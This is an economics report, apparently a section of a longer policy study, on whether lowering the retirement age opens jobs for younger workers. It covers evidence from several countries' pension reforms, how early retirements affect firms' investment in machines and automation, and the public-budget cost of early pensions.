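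These results are strong evidence against the strict lump-of-labour idea, in which every older worker who stays takes a job from a younger one. They are weaker evidence against a partial trade-off, because a boom raises employment at every age and can hide it. Suppose a boom adds five percentage points to the employment rates of both older and younger people, while later retirement adds three points for the old and takes one from the young. Employment then rises by eight points among the old and four among the young, and the joint rise hides the point that the young lost to later retirement.

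Researchers can adjust for economic growth, but not for everything else that changes at the same time. A pension reform also tends to cover a whole country at once, which leaves no unaffected region to compare with.

Country comparisons capture adjustments that take years and happen outside the firm. If one employer turns away a graduate who then finds work at another, a researcher who follows only the first employer would count a lost hire, though the country has not lost a job. Older workers' spending also supports jobs, mostly at other firms. Studies of single firms could therefore be right about the first few years, and country comparisons about the long run.

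### Why a firm may have no room for a newcomer

Many firms have a fixed number of posts, which economists call slots, at each level. A junior post opens only after someone at the top leaves and the people below are promoted in turn. If the person at the top stays until 65 instead of 62, everyone in the chain waits another three years, including a potential recruit who never competed with that person for a job.

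Other employers have a fixed wage budget, so the number of recruits they can hire depends on pay. Where pay rises with years of service, an older employee may earn 60,000 and a recruit 40,000. The employer can then hire three recruits for every two older employees who leave, a refill rate of 1.5.

A firm also has to want a replacement, which depends partly on how well a younger person can do the retiree's work. Boeri and colleagues describe two opposing effects of keeping an older worker. With the same equipment and customers, each additional worker adds less than the one before, so the firm wants fewer other workers of every age. But an experienced worker may make younger colleagues more productive, in which case the firm wants more of them.

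The balance probably varies by occupation. Bingley and Lanot (2025), in *Pension Reform, Retirement and Jobs for the Young*, used a Danish pension reform to study workers with only basic skills. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of one between young and old workers, and call the two groups perfect substitutes. Economists usually use that term for an infinite elasticity, where a firm would swap one group for the other at the slightest difference in cost, so an elasticity of one means the groups are much less interchangeable than the term suggests.

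In Italy and Germany, wages are hard to cut and workers are expensive to dismiss, so firms with more older staff than planned mostly adjust by hiring fewer people.

### Italy's sudden rise in the retirement age

In December 2011, during a debt crisis, a new Italian government raised the retirement age by up to six years for some workers. The change took effect the following month, so neither workers nor employers had time to prepare. Many workers who had planned to retire were locked in and had to wait. Bertoni and Brunello (2020), in *Does a Higher Retirement Age Reduce Youth Employment?*, put the number of locked-in workers at about 698,000 a year between 2012 and 2015, a fifth of all workers aged 55 to 70.

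At least four teams have studied how the reform affected other workers. *Labor substitutability and the impact of raising the retirement age* (Bovini and Paradisi, 2019) compares small and medium-sized firms whose employees close to retirement faced delays of different lengths. For example, the reform could delay retirement by a few months for three workers at one firm and by several years for three at another, depending on their exact ages, sex and contribution records. Boeri and colleagues used pension records to count the locked-in workers at each firm with more than 15 employees.

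Francesca Carta, Francesco D'Amuri and Till von Wachter studied larger firms and found the opposite. The figures here for their study and for Boeri and colleagues' study come from the 2024 *Rapporto sulla politica di bilancio* by Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office (UPB, called the PBO in the last section). Bertoni and Brunello compared 102 provinces instead of firms. Provinces with more people in their early sixties had more locked-in workers.

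| Study | Where the team looked | Change when older workers stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Bovini and Paradisi | Small and medium-sized firms | 0.29 fewer hires and 0.16 more layoffs per worker kept |
| Boeri and colleagues | Firms with more than 15 employees | 0.66 fewer middle-aged and 0.20 fewer young workers per locked-in worker |
| Bertoni and Brunello | Provinces | 0.20 fewer workers aged 30–54 and 0.27 fewer aged 16–29 per locked-in worker |
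| Carta and colleagues | Larger firms | 1.3% more middle-aged and 1.8% more young workers for every 10% more older ones |

Carta and colleagues think that experienced and younger staff complement each other, and that Italians had been retiring early enough that the locked-in workers were still productive. Labour costs and output at the firms they studied rose in step with employment. Firm size is plausibly part of the reason their findings conflict with those of Boeri and colleagues, since a large firm has more posts to move people between and can borrow more easily. It cannot be the whole reason, because Boeri and colleagues also studied large firms.

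Three of the four teams find a loss but disagree about who lost most. Boeri and colleagues find that it was middle-aged workers, which fits the idea of slots, because a 50-year-old is next in line for a 62-year-old's job. Bovini and Paradisi likewise report that layoffs fell hardest on other older workers in the same broad occupation. Bertoni and Brunello, who use provincial figures, find that people under 30 lost most. They calculate that the reform cut young people's employment by 5.8% in the average province, where it actually fell by 13.7%. Their result may differ because provincial figures include jobs at firms that closed and at firms with no locked-in workers of their own, such as shops whose customers had less to spend.

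Young people's job losses were especially large in the public sector. For every 1,000 locked-in workers, young people lost 118 public jobs and 155 private ones, even though far fewer of them work for the state. Governments often fix the number of posts in an office by law or budget, which comes close to the fixed number of jobs, or "lump of labour", that economists warn against assuming. A plan like House Bill 6954 might therefore open more jobs in Philippine government offices than in private companies.

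Employment and unemployment both rose in provinces with more locked-in workers, the reverse of the calculation at the start of the report. The unemployment figures also don't count many of the young people left without jobs. For every 1,000 locked-in workers, 273 fewer people under 30 were employed, but only 120 more were unemployed.

The trade-off between older and younger workers' jobs does not seem to have been limited to the recession, when few firms were growing. Bertoni and Brunello also studied earlier Italian reforms, which raised the retirement age in the late 1990s, when the economy was growing moderately. Using regional data for both periods, they found that young people lost 121 jobs per 1,000 locked-in workers in the 1990s and 168 after 2011, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is rough because the earlier reforms mostly affected people in their forties and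 early fifties.

### Evidence from the Netherlands, Germany and Austria

Italy's reform was unusually abrupt, whereas the Dutch government raised its pension age a few months at a time, announced each step well in advance, and acted while unemployment was falling. In *Longer careers*, Ferrari, Kabátek and Morris (2022) followed small and medium-sized Dutch firms with employees born between 1950 and 1953. Each step of three or four months led these employees to work about 1.6 months longer. Their firms hired fewer people in the months before these employees reached the old pension age and made up only part of the shortfall later, for a net loss of about half a month's normal hiring. Ferrari and colleagues found no sign that anyone lost a job as a result, but co-workers' earnings grew more slowly because they got fewer extra hours.

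The Dutch monthly records also show that growing firms mostly postponed hiring until the older worker had left. Shrinking firms cut hiring and hours permanently, because they had been counting on retirements to reduce their staff. If the pension age fell, growing firms would presumably hire a little sooner and shrinking firms would shrink a little sooner. A firm that is automating its work may well be shrinking.

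In Germany, women born before 1952 could draw a pension at 60 if they had contributed for long enough. For most of those born later, the earliest age was 63. *Crowded Career Ladders?* (Badalyan, 2026) studied about 160,000 private workplaces with 5 to 500 staff. It compared workplaces that employed the same number of women born around the cut-off but different numbers born after it. Each additional woman subject to the higher age led to 0.163 more older women staying on, 0.103 fewer outside hires and 0.075 fewer promotions among their colleagues. That works out to 0.63 fewer outside hires and 0.46 fewer promotions for each additional older woman who stayed.

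The two results should not be added together, because a promotion goes to someone who already has a job. The 0.63 figure is also not quite a refill rate. If a firm replaces its retiring accountant with one from a rival, the rival has a vacancy, and it may fill the post, automate it or drop it. Another person gains work only if the chain of vacancies ends with the hiring of someone who had no job.

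Middle-aged women lost the most promotions in Germany, as the idea of slots would predict. The losses were largest where many colleagues shared the older woman's occupation and competed for the same few posts. Colleagues in other occupations lost nothing on average, and their pay rose slightly where the older woman had specialised knowledge. So older workers seem to hold back the people directly below them but help some of the others, which may partly explain why the Italian studies conflict.

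The studies so far concern older people with jobs, but an Austrian scheme provides evidence about those without. From 1988 to 1993, the government let unemployed people aged 50 and over in selected regions draw benefits for up to 209 weeks, about four years, if they had worked long enough beforehand. Rafael Lalive, Camille Landais and Josef Zweimüller compared these regions with the rest of the country. They found that older people on the long benefit searched much less for work, and that unemployed people in the same regions who did not qualify found jobs faster. This advantage disappeared once the scheme ended.

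The Austrian result suggests that other applicants can benefit even when a retiree leaves no job behind, because they face less competition for existing vacancies. This changes who gets a job but does not by itself increase the number of jobs. The benefit would be greatest where many older people are looking for the same work as the young.

### The debate in South Korea

South Korea is having the same argument about raising its retirement age. Most employers there end contracts at 60, but people born in 1969 or later cannot draw the national pension until 65. According to Park (2026), in *Korea's push to raise retirement age brings fears over youth job market*, the ruling party reportedly wants to raise the retirement age to 61 in 2029 and then by a year every two years, reaching 65 in 2037. This is a mandatory retirement age, so raising it would let people keep their jobs longer without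 changing their pensions.

South Korea last raised its mandatory retirement age in 2016, to 60. Park (2026) reports in *Korea's employment dilemma* that the Bank of Korea, the central bank, found that each additional older worker between then and 2024 was associated with 0.4 to 1.5 fewer younger workers. The link was stronger at large and unionised companies. At many Korean employers, pay rises with years of service, so an older worker costs more than a younger one and a fixed wage budget would produce a figure above one. The bank therefore warns against raising the age without changing the pay system. It suggests that employers could rehire people on new contracts after they retire, as Japanese firms do.

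The range is wide, and it describes an association. The number of insured workers under 30 in Korea had fallen for 48 months in a row by August 2026, but part of that decline must come from the country's low birth rate.

Even critics of the plan do not expect older and younger workers to compete for every job. Small and medium-sized companies are short of workers, so a 62-year-old who stays at one does not take a job from a younger person. The competition is for posts at large corporations and in the public sector, where total headcount and wage budgets are fixed. Kim Sung-hee, a labour studies professor at Korea University, argues that the generations mostly want different jobs and have different skills, but accepts that they could clash over those posts. If Kim is right, a lower retirement age would mainly help young Koreans who could already find work to get better jobs.

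### Whether the effect reverses when the age falls

Badalyan cites some evidence that employers respond similarly when they lose a worker for other reasons. After a sudden death, they hire about 0.4 additional people, according to Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining. When a woman goes on maternity leave, they hire about 0.3 in Germany and 0.35 in Denmark. These figures are somewhat below Badalyan's 0.63 but far from both zero and one. However, a retirement is usually permanent and expected, whereas maternity leave is temporary and a sudden death gives the employer no time to plan.

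Older cases in which governments lowered the retirement age are less encouraging. In 1972 Germany let men retire at 63 instead of 65. The employment rate of people aged 55 to 64 fell by seven percentage points in four years, but employment of the young did not rise. Denmark introduced an early-retirement programme in 1979, partly to make room for younger workers. Labour force participation among men aged 60 to 64 soon dropped from 80% to 60%, while participation among men aged 20 to 24 stayed the same for a decade.

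Boeri and colleagues describe both cases but warn that such national figures cannot establish cause and effect. The 1970s brought oil shocks and rising unemployment, and youth employment might have been even lower without the reforms. The Danish participation rate is also a poor test because it counts the unemployed, so a young man who moved from unemployment into a retiree's job would not have changed it. Still, neither country had the visible surge in youth employment that a refill rate near one should have produced.

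Lowering the retirement age may lead firms to fill fewer of the vacated jobs than studies of raising it suggest. When a higher age keeps a worker in a job, the firm must keep paying that person, and cutting other staff is one of the few ways to find the money. When a worker retires, the firm can hire a replacement, but it can also divide the work among the remaining staff, buy a machine or keep the savings. It may also be unable to find anyone suitable, since the retiree has knowledge that a newcomer lacks.

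Lowering the retirement age would also create most of the extra vacancies at once. Suppose a firm has two employees of every age from 20 to 64, or 90 in all, and each year hires two 20-year-olds to replace the two who turn 65. If the retirement age drops to 60 and everyone retires at the new age, the ten employees aged 60 to 64 leave immediately, creating ten extra vacancies. After that, two people turn 60 and retire each year, as many as before the reform, so there are no more extra vacancies. People who graduate in the year of the reform could benefit a great deal, but five years later graduates would find the usual two openings.

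The Italian evidence fits this pattern. Bovini and Paradisi found that the effects on hiring and layoffs grew at first, then faded as the workers whose retirement had been delayed left. A government facing decades of automation would need to keep lowering the retirement age to steadily create extra vacancies.

### Hiring after Quota 100

Italy's Quota 100, which let people with long careers retire at 62 between 2019 and 2021, is the best recent test of a lower retirement age. Its supporters hoped for at least three new jobs per retiree, according to UPB, Italy's parliamentary budget office. IRPET, a research institute in Tuscany, doubted this from the start because young workers might lack the skills to replace those who left (IRPET 2018).

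The *XX Rapporto annuale* (2021), from Italy's national pension institute (INPS), tracks hires minus departures at private firms outside farming that lost at least one employee to the Quota 100 early-retirement scheme. The balance was rising in 2018, when the government was subsidising new contracts, and levelled off after the first people retired under the scheme in April 2019. INPS found no clear sign of extra hiring but did not rule out that firms replaced a few of the retirees. It also found no significant positive relationship between the number of retirees and workforce growth across provinces and industries.

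This is weaker evidence against refilling than it sounds. The departures presumably include the retirees, so a level balance means that firms hired about as many people as they lost. Similarly, if firms replaced every retiree, the workforce would not grow, and no positive relationship would appear. The pandemic also disrupted hiring in 2020, so only the 2019 data are of much use.

UPB later examined the whole period from 2014 to 2023, in which Italy loosened its pension rules several times. On average, each retirement was associated with one replacement on a temporary contract, 0.7 other temporary hires, and 1.7 conversions of temporary contracts into permanent ones. The conversions benefit the workers involved but do not add to employment. They may have happened partly because the law limits temporary staff to 20% of a firm's permanent staff, so an employer who replaces a permanent worker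 with a temporary one may have to give another temporary worker a permanent contract.

If each retirement led to 1.7 hires, earlier retirement would raise total employment, which is hard to reconcile with most studies of the 2011 reform. UPB's estimate covers ordinary retirements as well as early ones. It also comes from comparing provinces over time, so it cannot show that the retirements caused the hiring. Firms were also recruiting under looser employment law after 2015. The estimate does suggest that firms can fill more of the jobs retirees leave in a recovering economy than they did in the years after 2011.

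SHARE's *Italy's early retirement reform harmed both workers and the party* (2026) gives a much lower figure of about one young worker hired for every three people who retired under Quota 100. SHARE, which runs a large European survey of people over 50, attributes this to unnamed "post-mortem studies". The article discusses Fiorentino and Mandile's *The Unintended Costs of Early Retirement Policies* (2026), but their research concerns mental health, trust in institutions and votes. Neither INPS nor UPB reports such a ratio for Quota 100.

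The figure may have come from research on a different reform, though this is only a guess. For the 2011 rise in the retirement age, Bertoni and Brunello divide the 273 jobs that young people lost by the 833 that older people kept and get 0.33, or about one young worker for every three older ones. Without a named source, the claim should not count as evidence about Quota 100. Even if it is correct, it understates the refill rate because it leaves out hires over 30.

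### An illustration with 1,000 workers

Reversing Bertoni and Brunello's figures gives a rough idea of what a lower retirement age might do. For every 1,000 locked-in workers, employment rose by 833 among people aged 55 to 70 and fell by 472 among younger people. The first number is below 1,000 partly because some locked-in workers lost their jobs or would have stayed anyway. If a government lowered the age for 1,000 similar workers and the effects were exactly reversed, older people would leave 833 jobs and younger people would gain 472, including 273 for people under 30. The economy would have 361 fewer jobs.

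The refill rate in this example is 0.47 per worker the reform affects, or 0.57 per job that an older person leaves. The rest of the example uses 0.47.

Automation could lower the refill rate. If employers automated 30% of the vacated jobs and refilled the others at the same rate as before, the overall rate would fall from 0.47 to about 0.33 (0.47 × 0.7). Younger people would gain 330 jobs, and the net loss would rise to 503.

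| Illustration, per 1,000 workers affected | Jobs older people leave | Jobs younger people gain | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results up to 2015, reversed | 833 | 472 | −361 |
| The same, with 30% of vacated jobs automated | 833 | 330 | −503 |
| Results up to 2018, reversed | about 670 | about 920 | about +250 |

None of these estimates is a forecast, and the last row gives reason to be cautious about the other two. When Bertoni and Brunello added three more years of data, they found that firms had kept fewer older workers and cut many more younger ones, probably because the firms had had time to get around the rules on dismissal. Applied in reverse, that result implies that a lower retirement age would create jobs on balance. But Italy overhauled its employment law in 2015, which makes the later years hard to interpret, and Bertoni and Brunello treat them with caution. Even in the results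 up to 2015, the net effect changes sign if they leave out each province's own trend. The evidence that younger people gain something is much firmer than the evidence on whether total employment rises or falls.

The effect of automation also depends on which jobs employers automate. If they automate only jobs they would have left empty anyway, younger people still gain 472 jobs. If they automate only jobs they would otherwise have refilled, automation removes 250 of those jobs (30% of 833), and younger people gain 222, a refill rate of 0.22.

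## How early retirements change firms' investment in machines

In the last section's example with 1,000 workers, employers automate some of the jobs that retirees leave. Whether real employers would do so depends on two opposing effects. When workers retire, labour becomes scarcer and more expensive, so a machine that does the same work becomes a better buy. But experienced workers keep old equipment running and know how to fit new equipment in alongside it, so a firm that loses them may put off buying new machines.

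A lower retirement age would speed up the automation it is meant to compensate for if the scarcity of workers affects firms more than the loss of retirees' know-how. If the lost know-how matters more, automation would slow down, but only because firms would be worse at using machines.

### Scarce labour as a reason to automate

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and makes ten parts an hour, so labour costs $3 a part. A machine could make each part for $3.20, so the firm keeps the worker. If a shortage of workers pushes the wage up to $33, labour costs $3.30 a part and the firm buys the machine.

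*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) tests this idea by comparing robot adoption in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. It measures ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55, using forecasts up to 2025 because a robot lasts about 12 years and buyers have to look ahead. A 10-percentage-point rise in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about 3 over the period. Ageing alone explains about 35% of the differences between countries, and about half of the gap between Germany and the United States.

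Birth rates between 1950 and 1985 predict robot adoption in much the same way as ageing does, so robots did not cause the ageing. Ageing countries imported more automatic welding machines and machine tools, but not more computers or hand-operated tools.

However, the shortage was of younger workers, not those near retirement. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that people under 56 do most of the manual production work that robots can take over, while older people more often work in offices and services. In their model, older workers' services make production workers more valuable. Taken literally, this implies that early retirement would lower production workers' wages and weaken firms' incentive to buy robots. The data cannot show whether this happens, because the ageing measure counts everyone over 55, whether or not they work.

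American farming provides a more direct test of what happens when workers suddenly leave. Under the Bracero programme, Mexican labourers worked on American farms for a season at a time. They made up about 11% of seasonal farm workers in 1964, and the US government ended the programme that December. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, counted patents for harvesting and mowing machinery that mentioned any of 16 crops. Among these crops, foreign workers' share of seasonal labour ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce.

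Patents for a crop rose by 3.3% after the programme ended for each additional percentage point of foreign labour the crop had used in 1964. A crop one standard deviation (about 16 points) more dependent on foreign labour gained almost three extra patents a year, compared with an average of four. The effect peaked after three or four years and lasted for at least 15. It was strongest for harvesting, which took about half of all labour hours. San found no clear effect on patents for working the soil, which took about 15%.

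This is good evidence that scarce labour encourages people to invent labour-saving machines. But the machines did not make up for the lost workers. In states that had used braceros, farm values fell in the counties that had depended most on these workers, and stayed lower into the 1980s.

### Germany's sudden loss of experienced staff

The best evidence on early retirement itself comes from Germany's 2014 reform, which let people with 45 years of contributions retire at 63 on a full pension. *Early Retirement, Capital Adjustment, and Technology Adoption* (Klemm, 2025) studies how the reform affected employers. The government announced the details in January 2014, and the law took effect in July. Everyone who qualified and was already past 63 could leave immediately, up to 29 months early, so employers had almost no time to prepare.

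Klemm calculated how exposed each firm was from its staff list on 1 May 2014:

exposure = total months by which eligible staff could retire early / (24 × number of employees)

Suppose a firm has 50 employees, one of whom could retire 24 months early and another 12 months early. Its exposure is 36 / (24 × 50), or 3%, so it could unexpectedly lose 3% of its labour over two years. Klemm could not see complete contribution records, so he counted everyone born between August 1949 and July 1951 who had no university degree. Some of these people did not qualify, and others chose to stay. Each percentage point of exposure raised the share of staff who retired in 2014 by only about 0.33 points, from a base of about 1.1%.

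The sample contains 654 firms, of which 280 had some exposure. The median among those 280 was 1.2%, and a tenth of them had more than 3.6%. Klemm then estimated an event study, which tracks the gap between more and less exposed firms year by year:

outcome = firm effect + year effect + *β*ₜ × exposure + *γ*ₜ × share of staff aged 56–61 + error

The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the year effect removes anything that affected all firms equally. The coefficient *β*ₜ measures how much more the outcome had changed since 2013 at exposed firms. If *β*ₜ is close to zero before 2013 and moves away from zero afterwards, the reform is a plausible cause of the change.

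More exposed firms had less capital (the estimated value of their buildings, machines and other equipment) by the end of 2014. By 2016 they had about 0.8% less for each percentage point of exposure, which is about 0.9% less at the median exposed firm and 2.9% less at a firm with an exposure of 3.6%. On balance, firms did not buy machines to replace the people who had left.

The table contains Klemm's other main estimates, with 95% margins of error calculated from his standard errors. Each estimate is the change in percentage points for one point of exposure.

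| Outcome | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Firm dropped a planned investment in innovation, 2014 | +1.7 | +0.2 to +3.3 |
| Worker reports new technology at work, 2016–2020 | −4.2 | −6.7 to −1.7 |
| Firm made a profit, 2014 | 0.0 | −1.6 to +1.6 |
| Firm made a profit, 2015 | −2.7 | −5.2 to −0.2 |
| Firm made a profit, 2016 | −0.8 | −2.9 to +1.2 |
| Firm made a profit, 2017 | −1.0 | −3.3 to +1.2 |

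Revenue fell later than capital, dropping sharply in 2016 and 2017. Value added, which is revenue minus the cost of purchased goods and services, declined from 2017. Exposed firms whose capital grew slowly also bought more of what they had previously made themselves.

The fall in capital came from firms with up to 60 employees. Larger firms did not cut back, and their capital may have grown in later years, though the increase is not statistically significant. Total employment changed similarly in both groups, so greater staff losses do not explain why small firms cut investment and larger ones did not.

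### How lost know-how can stop an investment

Klemm attributes this to long-serving workers' tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and seldom write down. A new machine tool, for example, has to run at a speed that suits the rest of the production line, and the person who knows the line's quirks may be 63 and close to retirement. Klemm also cites press reports that Boeing had relied on experienced machinists to teach newcomers, and that this training broke down after many of them retired during the pandemic.

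In Klemm's model, a recruit trained by an experienced colleague supplies one unit of effective labour, and an untrained recruit supplies only *θ*, less than one. The return on another unit of capital is proportional to *θ*^(1−*α*), where *α* measures the importance of capital in production. If *α* is a third and *θ* is 0.8, the return is about 14% lower without training. A machine that used to earn 13% a year would then earn 11.2%. If the firm needs 12% to cover interest and wear, it will not replace the machine when it breaks.

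When experienced workers retire early, upgrading machines becomes less worthwhile because the firm gains less from a new machine and pays more to install it. For example, a new machine might be worth €10,000 more to the firm than the old one and cost €9,000 to install. With untrained staff, the gain shrinks to about €8,600, and installation might cost €12,000 because nobody remembers how the old system works. The firm then waits for a much better machine.

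Klemm also considers whether firms shrank because they could not replace retirees or because they ran short of cash. However, firms kept hiring, and capital fell before either employment or revenue did. This timing is persuasive evidence against a cash shortage but weaker evidence against a staff shortage, since a manager who expects to run a smaller business can cancel an order for machines immediately.

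The event study does not adjust for trends in particular industries, so a slump in trades with many older craftsmen could look like an effect of the reform. Klemm also includes only firms with a complete ten-year record of capital, which leaves out any that closed. The result for new technology looks the most dramatic but is less certain than the one for capital. The survey covered new technology only in 2018 and 2020, so its data can't show whether exposed firms were already slower to adopt it before 2014.

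In Klemm's study, "capital" includes vans and buildings, and "new technology" includes tools that help workers as well as machines that replace them. His results therefore show that sudden retirements slowed investment in general. This probably slowed automation too, but he did not measure it separately.

### Investment also fell when older workers stayed

*Impact of Raising the Retirement Age on Firms* (Hut, 2024) studies a Dutch reform that sharply raised the effective retirement age for people born after 1950. For each additional older worker who stayed, firms employed 0.6 fewer younger workers and invested €6,000 less a year. The fall in investment is the opposite of what might be expected if losing older workers also reduces investment.

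Firms with low free cash flow, the money left after paying for running costs and investments, made most of the cuts. Many firms had expected to replace a well-paid older worker with a cheaper young one. With the salaries from the last section's example, €60,000 and €40,000, each year that the replacement is delayed costs the firm €20,000. A firm with money in the bank can cover that, but one without has to cut something, and buying a machine is easier to postpone than paying wages. Only the firms short of cash lost revenue and profit.

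The German and Dutch findings are compatible because both reforms disrupted firms' existing plans. German firms lost workers before they could pass on their knowledge, and Dutch firms had to keep paying workers they had expected to leave. Hut's result therefore does not imply that a lower retirement age would raise investment, although firms short of cash could benefit from lower wage bills.

### Notice, skills, size and time

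The amount of notice employers had probably explains much of the difference between the German result and the one for ageing countries. Employers can foresee ageing decades ahead, whereas German employers had about six months' notice. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that current and future ageing predicts robot adoption, but past ageing does not. Hut found that Dutch firms with more time to respond adjusted more smoothly and lost less profit.

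The skills of the workers who leave also matter. Braceros mostly picked crops, work that machines could take over without their help, while the German retirees had often spent decades at one firm. But a shortage of less skilled workers does not always lead to more machines. Klemm cites research by Michael Clemens and Ethan Lewis, which found that American firms invested less when they lost a visa lottery for low-skilled foreign workers.

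A shortage of young workers can also slow firms' adoption of new technology. Lipowski (2023) argues in *No Kids, No Tech* that this happened in German firms because some technologies need skills that workers must already have or learn. Young recruits usually cost less to train on a new machine, while older colleagues know the work it has to fit into. If employers replace retirees with young people, a lower retirement age could slow adoption at first and help it later.

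Large firms seem to cope better than small ones when workers retire earlier or later than expected. In a workshop of 20 people, only one may know how to reset an old press, while a factory of 500 probably has several such people and a manual. Carta, D'Amuri and Von Wachter, in *Older Workers, Pension Reforms and Firm Outcomes*, similarly conclude that medium and large Italian firms could accommodate the older workers whom the 2011 reform kept in their jobs.

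Finally, the studies cover different lengths of time. A firm has to decide within months whether to replace a retiree, but inventors may take years to design a machine for a whole industry. San followed patents for two decades, whereas Klemm's data on capital end four years after the reform. German firms could still respond to scarce labour by automating more, but too late for Klemm's data to include it.

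A government that wanted to lower the retirement age without disrupting firms would announce the change years ahead and phase it in. That would give older workers time to train successors, but it would also give employers time to find machines to use instead of hiring successors. The schedule that is best for firms may therefore not be best for young people who want the jobs.

### Whether AI can preserve what retirees know

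If AI could record what experienced workers know, early retirement would reduce investment less. In the example above, raising *θ* from 0.8 to 0.95 would bring the return back up to about 12.6%, enough to justify replacing the machine. Labour would still be scarcer, so firms would have more reason to automate.

There is some evidence that AI can help with this. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that language models can infer tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour, put it into words and help pass it on to novices. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which AI assistance raised the output of novices and low-skilled workers by 34% but hardly helped the most experienced. That is what one would expect if the AI supplied what workers normally learn from experience, though answering customers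 is very different work from recalibrating a press.

Engineers are also building such systems for industry. *IM-Chat* (2025) describes an assistant that uses manuals and expert knowledge to advise operators in injection moulding, a way of making plastic parts. *Expert Mind* (2026) presents a prototype that colleagues can question, built from interviews and recordings of energy specialists, but it only proposes a way to measure how faithfully the prototype preserves the specialists' knowledge.

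None of this research tests whether firms that lose experienced staff invest more when they have such a system. The systems also need the expert's cooperation, or at least a record of the expert's decisions, before the expert leaves. A reform as abrupt as Germany's would give firms little time to get either.

AI may also change who holds a firm's know-how. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) traced productivity gains from AI investment to durable, firm-specific knowledge that workers gain on the job, especially in jobs that require AI skills. If those workers are mostly younger, firms would lose less when a 62-year-old retires, but they would still depend on workers who know their systems and will eventually retire.

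## What a lower retirement age costs the public budget

When a worker retires early, the state starts paying a pension sooner. It may also lose the tax on the worker's wage, save on unemployment benefit, and collect tax from whoever takes over the job. The net cost therefore depends on who retires and on how many of their jobs employers refill.

### The yearly cost of one early retiree

Suppose a 61-year-old who has lost a job takes an early pension, and would otherwise have drawn unemployment benefit until the normal retirement age. If the pension is €20,000 a year and the benefit is €15,000, the pension costs the state only €5,000 a year more. The state loses no tax on wages, because the person would not have been earning any.

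A 61-year-old who leaves a job costs the state much more. The state pays the €20,000 pension and loses the income tax and social contributions on the wage, say €16,000, for a total of €36,000. If someone on benefit takes over the job, the state saves €15,000 in benefit and collects perhaps €12,000 in tax, since a new hire usually earns less. But employers refill only some of the jobs. If they refill 47% of them, as the Italian evidence implied, the state recovers an average of about €12,700 per retiree (47% of €27,000), and the net cost is about €23,300.

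A real scheme attracts both kinds of people, so its average cost lies somewhere in between:

cost per early retiree = *P* − *db* + (1 − *d*) × [*T* − *r*(*b* + *t*)]

Here *P* is the pension, *b* the unemployment benefit, and *d* the share of early retirees who would otherwise draw that benefit. *T* is the tax lost on a retiree's wage, *r* the refill rate, and *t* the tax a new hire pays. The formula assumes that every new hire was drawing unemployment benefit before being hired.

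Just over 8% of the people who used Italy's Quota 100 had been on income support. With *d* at 0.08, an early retiree costs about €21,800 a year. In a scheme mostly for displaced workers, with *d* at 0.8, the cost falls to about €8,700. The table gives the cost at other refill rates, including 0.33, the rate if employers automated 30% of the vacated jobs.

| Refill rate | Yearly cost if 8% would otherwise be on benefit | Yearly cost if 80% would otherwise be on benefit |
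|---|---|---|
| 0 | €33,500 | €11,200 |
| 0.33 | €25,300 | €9,400 |
| 0.47 | €21,800 | €8,700 |
| 1 | €8,700 | €5,800 |

Targeting also limits the extra cost if the refill rate is lower than expected. If the rate is 0.33 instead of 0.47, the open scheme costs about €3,500 more per person and the targeted one about €750 more. An open scheme is very unlikely to pay for itself, because retirements from employment would cost the state nothing only if employers hired four people for every three who left.

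The targeted scheme is a cheap form of income support but does little for younger people who want jobs. For every 1,000 early retirees, it opens about 94 jobs for others, compared with about 432 under the open scheme. Each of those 432 jobs costs the state roughly €50,000 a year.

Assuming that new hires were on benefit understates the cost of the open scheme. Graduates looking for a first job often do not qualify for unemployment benefit, so hiring them saves the state less. If none of the new hires had been on benefit, the cost at *d* = 0.08 would rise to about €28,300. The formula also leaves out people who would have retired anyway and now get a larger pension, as many Germans did when they could claim a full pension at 63. They raise the cost without vacating any additional jobs.

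French estimates suggest that the share of people who would otherwise be on benefits can be well above 8% when the pension age applies to everyone. COR's *Le pilotage de l’équilibre financier du système de retraite* (2026), from France's official pensions advisory council, cites government research which found that when the minimum pension age is raised, higher spending on sickness, disability, unemployment and other benefits cancels nearly a third of the pension savings in the short run. In the example, *db* is a third of *P* when *d* is about 0.44, which gives a cost of about €15,200. The share was lower under Quota 100 partly because its contribution rule excluded many unemployed people.

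### How a smaller pension repays the cost

The state recovers early pension payments only slowly through an actuarial reduction. If a worker claims €20,000 a year from age 60 instead of €25,000 from 65, the state pays an extra €100,000 by the time she is 65 and then saves €5,000 a year. Ignoring interest, it breaks even when she is 85.

The reduction does not replace the lost tax on her wage. If she left a job, the state still loses about €3,300 a year for five years, even after counting what it gains from refilled jobs. If she had already lost her job, the state gains overall, because it saves €75,000 in unemployment benefit over the five years and recovers the pension payments later. In effect, she pays for her own unemployment with a smaller pension for life, so a low cost to the budget can come at great expense to the people the policy is meant to help.

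Even a fully neutral reduction leaves the state with a debt. If 1,000 people a year retire on these terms, the yearly shortfall reaches €100 million in the fifth year, then falls to zero by the 25th. By then the state has borrowed €1.25 billion. It does not repay this debt while the scheme continues, because each new group of early retirees replaces one that has finished repaying.

The state may also not recover the full cost of early pensions by reducing them. People who do not expect to live long have more reason to claim early, and some will die before the reductions have repaid their extra years of pension. If the state guarantees a minimum pension, it will have to top up the smallest reduced pensions.

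### What it cost in Italy, Finland and Poland

Quota 100 cost less than the Italian government had budgeted, mainly because fewer people took the option than the government had assumed. PBO puts the spending at about €23 billion, including projected spending for 2022 to 2025. The original law had set aside €33.5 billion. The government cut that sum within months, but the total was still more than €5 billion below the reduced budget. PBO points out that overestimating is also a problem, because money reserved for pensions is not available for other programmes.

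PBO expected that more than 450,000 people might eventually use the scheme, at a cost of about €51,000 per person. They retired an average of 2.3 years early, so each year of early retirement cost about €22,000. The similarity to the €21,800 in the example is a coincidence, because PBO's figure covers spending but leaves out lost taxes and refilled jobs.

The state will recover part of the money. A private-sector employee who retired a year early gave up 3.8% of their pension for life, so over 20 years the state recovers about three quarters of what it paid for the extra year. Most of this recovery comes after 2025.

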